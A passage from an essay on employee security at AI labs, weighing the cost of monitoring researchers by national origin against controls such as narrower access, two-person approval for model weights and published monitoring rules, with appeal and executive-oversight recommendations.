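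The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said it had created a harmful perception that the government applied a lower standard of proof to people with ties to China. His review found no evidence that prosecutors had acted out of bias.

The damage went beyond the defendants. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Worried people may have been more likely to answer, but the figures are still very high. A lab whose Chinese-born researchers felt like this could lose them to competitors, including some in China. Those who stayed would also be less likely to tell the lab if Chinese officials threatened their families, which is one of the things it most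 needs to know.

A lab can test whether its monitoring programme singles out staff because of their national origin. Once a year, someone outside the security team could compare how often foreign-born staff and other staff in similar jobs were flagged, investigated and cleared. If the lab investigates one group more often but finds no more breaches in that group than in the other, its indicators are probably flagging people for their origin.

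### Controls that depend less on trust

Every security measure asks employees to trust somebody. The measures below differ in how much they need to know about each person.

| Measure | What the lab needs to know about a person | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower access | Which projects they work on | Slows down research, and hides problems from people who might object |
| Two-person approval | What they want to do, and why | Busy colleagues approve requests without reading them |
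| Activity monitoring with published rules | Which files they open and where data goes | Misses people who steal their own work |
| Monitoring of finances and mood | Much of their private life | Mostly flags innocent people |

Narrower access applies to everyone on a project alike, so it doesn't single anyone out as a suspect, but it still affects trust. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had begun to restrict information about new products and algorithms to small groups. While the company was developing its o1 model, staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared offices. Such restrictions make it harder for researchers to help one another, and safety researchers can't report dangerous tests they aren't allowed to see. A lab that restricts access to its projects should give some safety staff access to all of them, with stricter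 controls on what those staff can copy.

Two-person approval means nobody can do something dangerous, such as copying model weights, unless a colleague agrees. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced this for access to its weights, along with limits on how much data can leave its network. In the example lab, a thief who needed approval from a randomly chosen colleague would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching another compromised employee. The greater danger is an honest colleague who approves 30 requests a day and has stopped reading them. The lab should keep such requests rare and occasionally send a false one to see whether anybody objects.

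Tomczak, Lanzo and Aguinis (2017) recommend telling employees about any monitoring that remains and restricting it to behaviour at work. They also recommend using it for learning rather than deterrence, which is advice a security programme can't fully follow. A lab can still publish what it records, why, who can see it and when it deletes it, while keeping its alert thresholds secret. Google has published how Facade works in some detail and evidently thinks the program is still useful.

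The same rules should apply to executives. They often have access to more information than anyone else, and spies have good reason to target them. Exempting them would leave a gap in security and lead other staff to think the monitoring is about rank. A group that doesn't report to the chief executive, such as a board committee with its own outside adviser, should review alerts about senior staff. The same committee could check a sample of analysts' ordinary searches each quarter to see whether they had a written reason for them.

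An employee who loses access to a project should be able to appeal to someone who had no part in the decision. The lab should explain the decision to the employee as soon as doing so would not endanger an inquiry. If the lab was wrong, it should restore the access and tell everyone who knew about the suspicion that it was unfounded. Otherwise an innocent researcher could keep losing projects because colleagues remember that security once investigated her.
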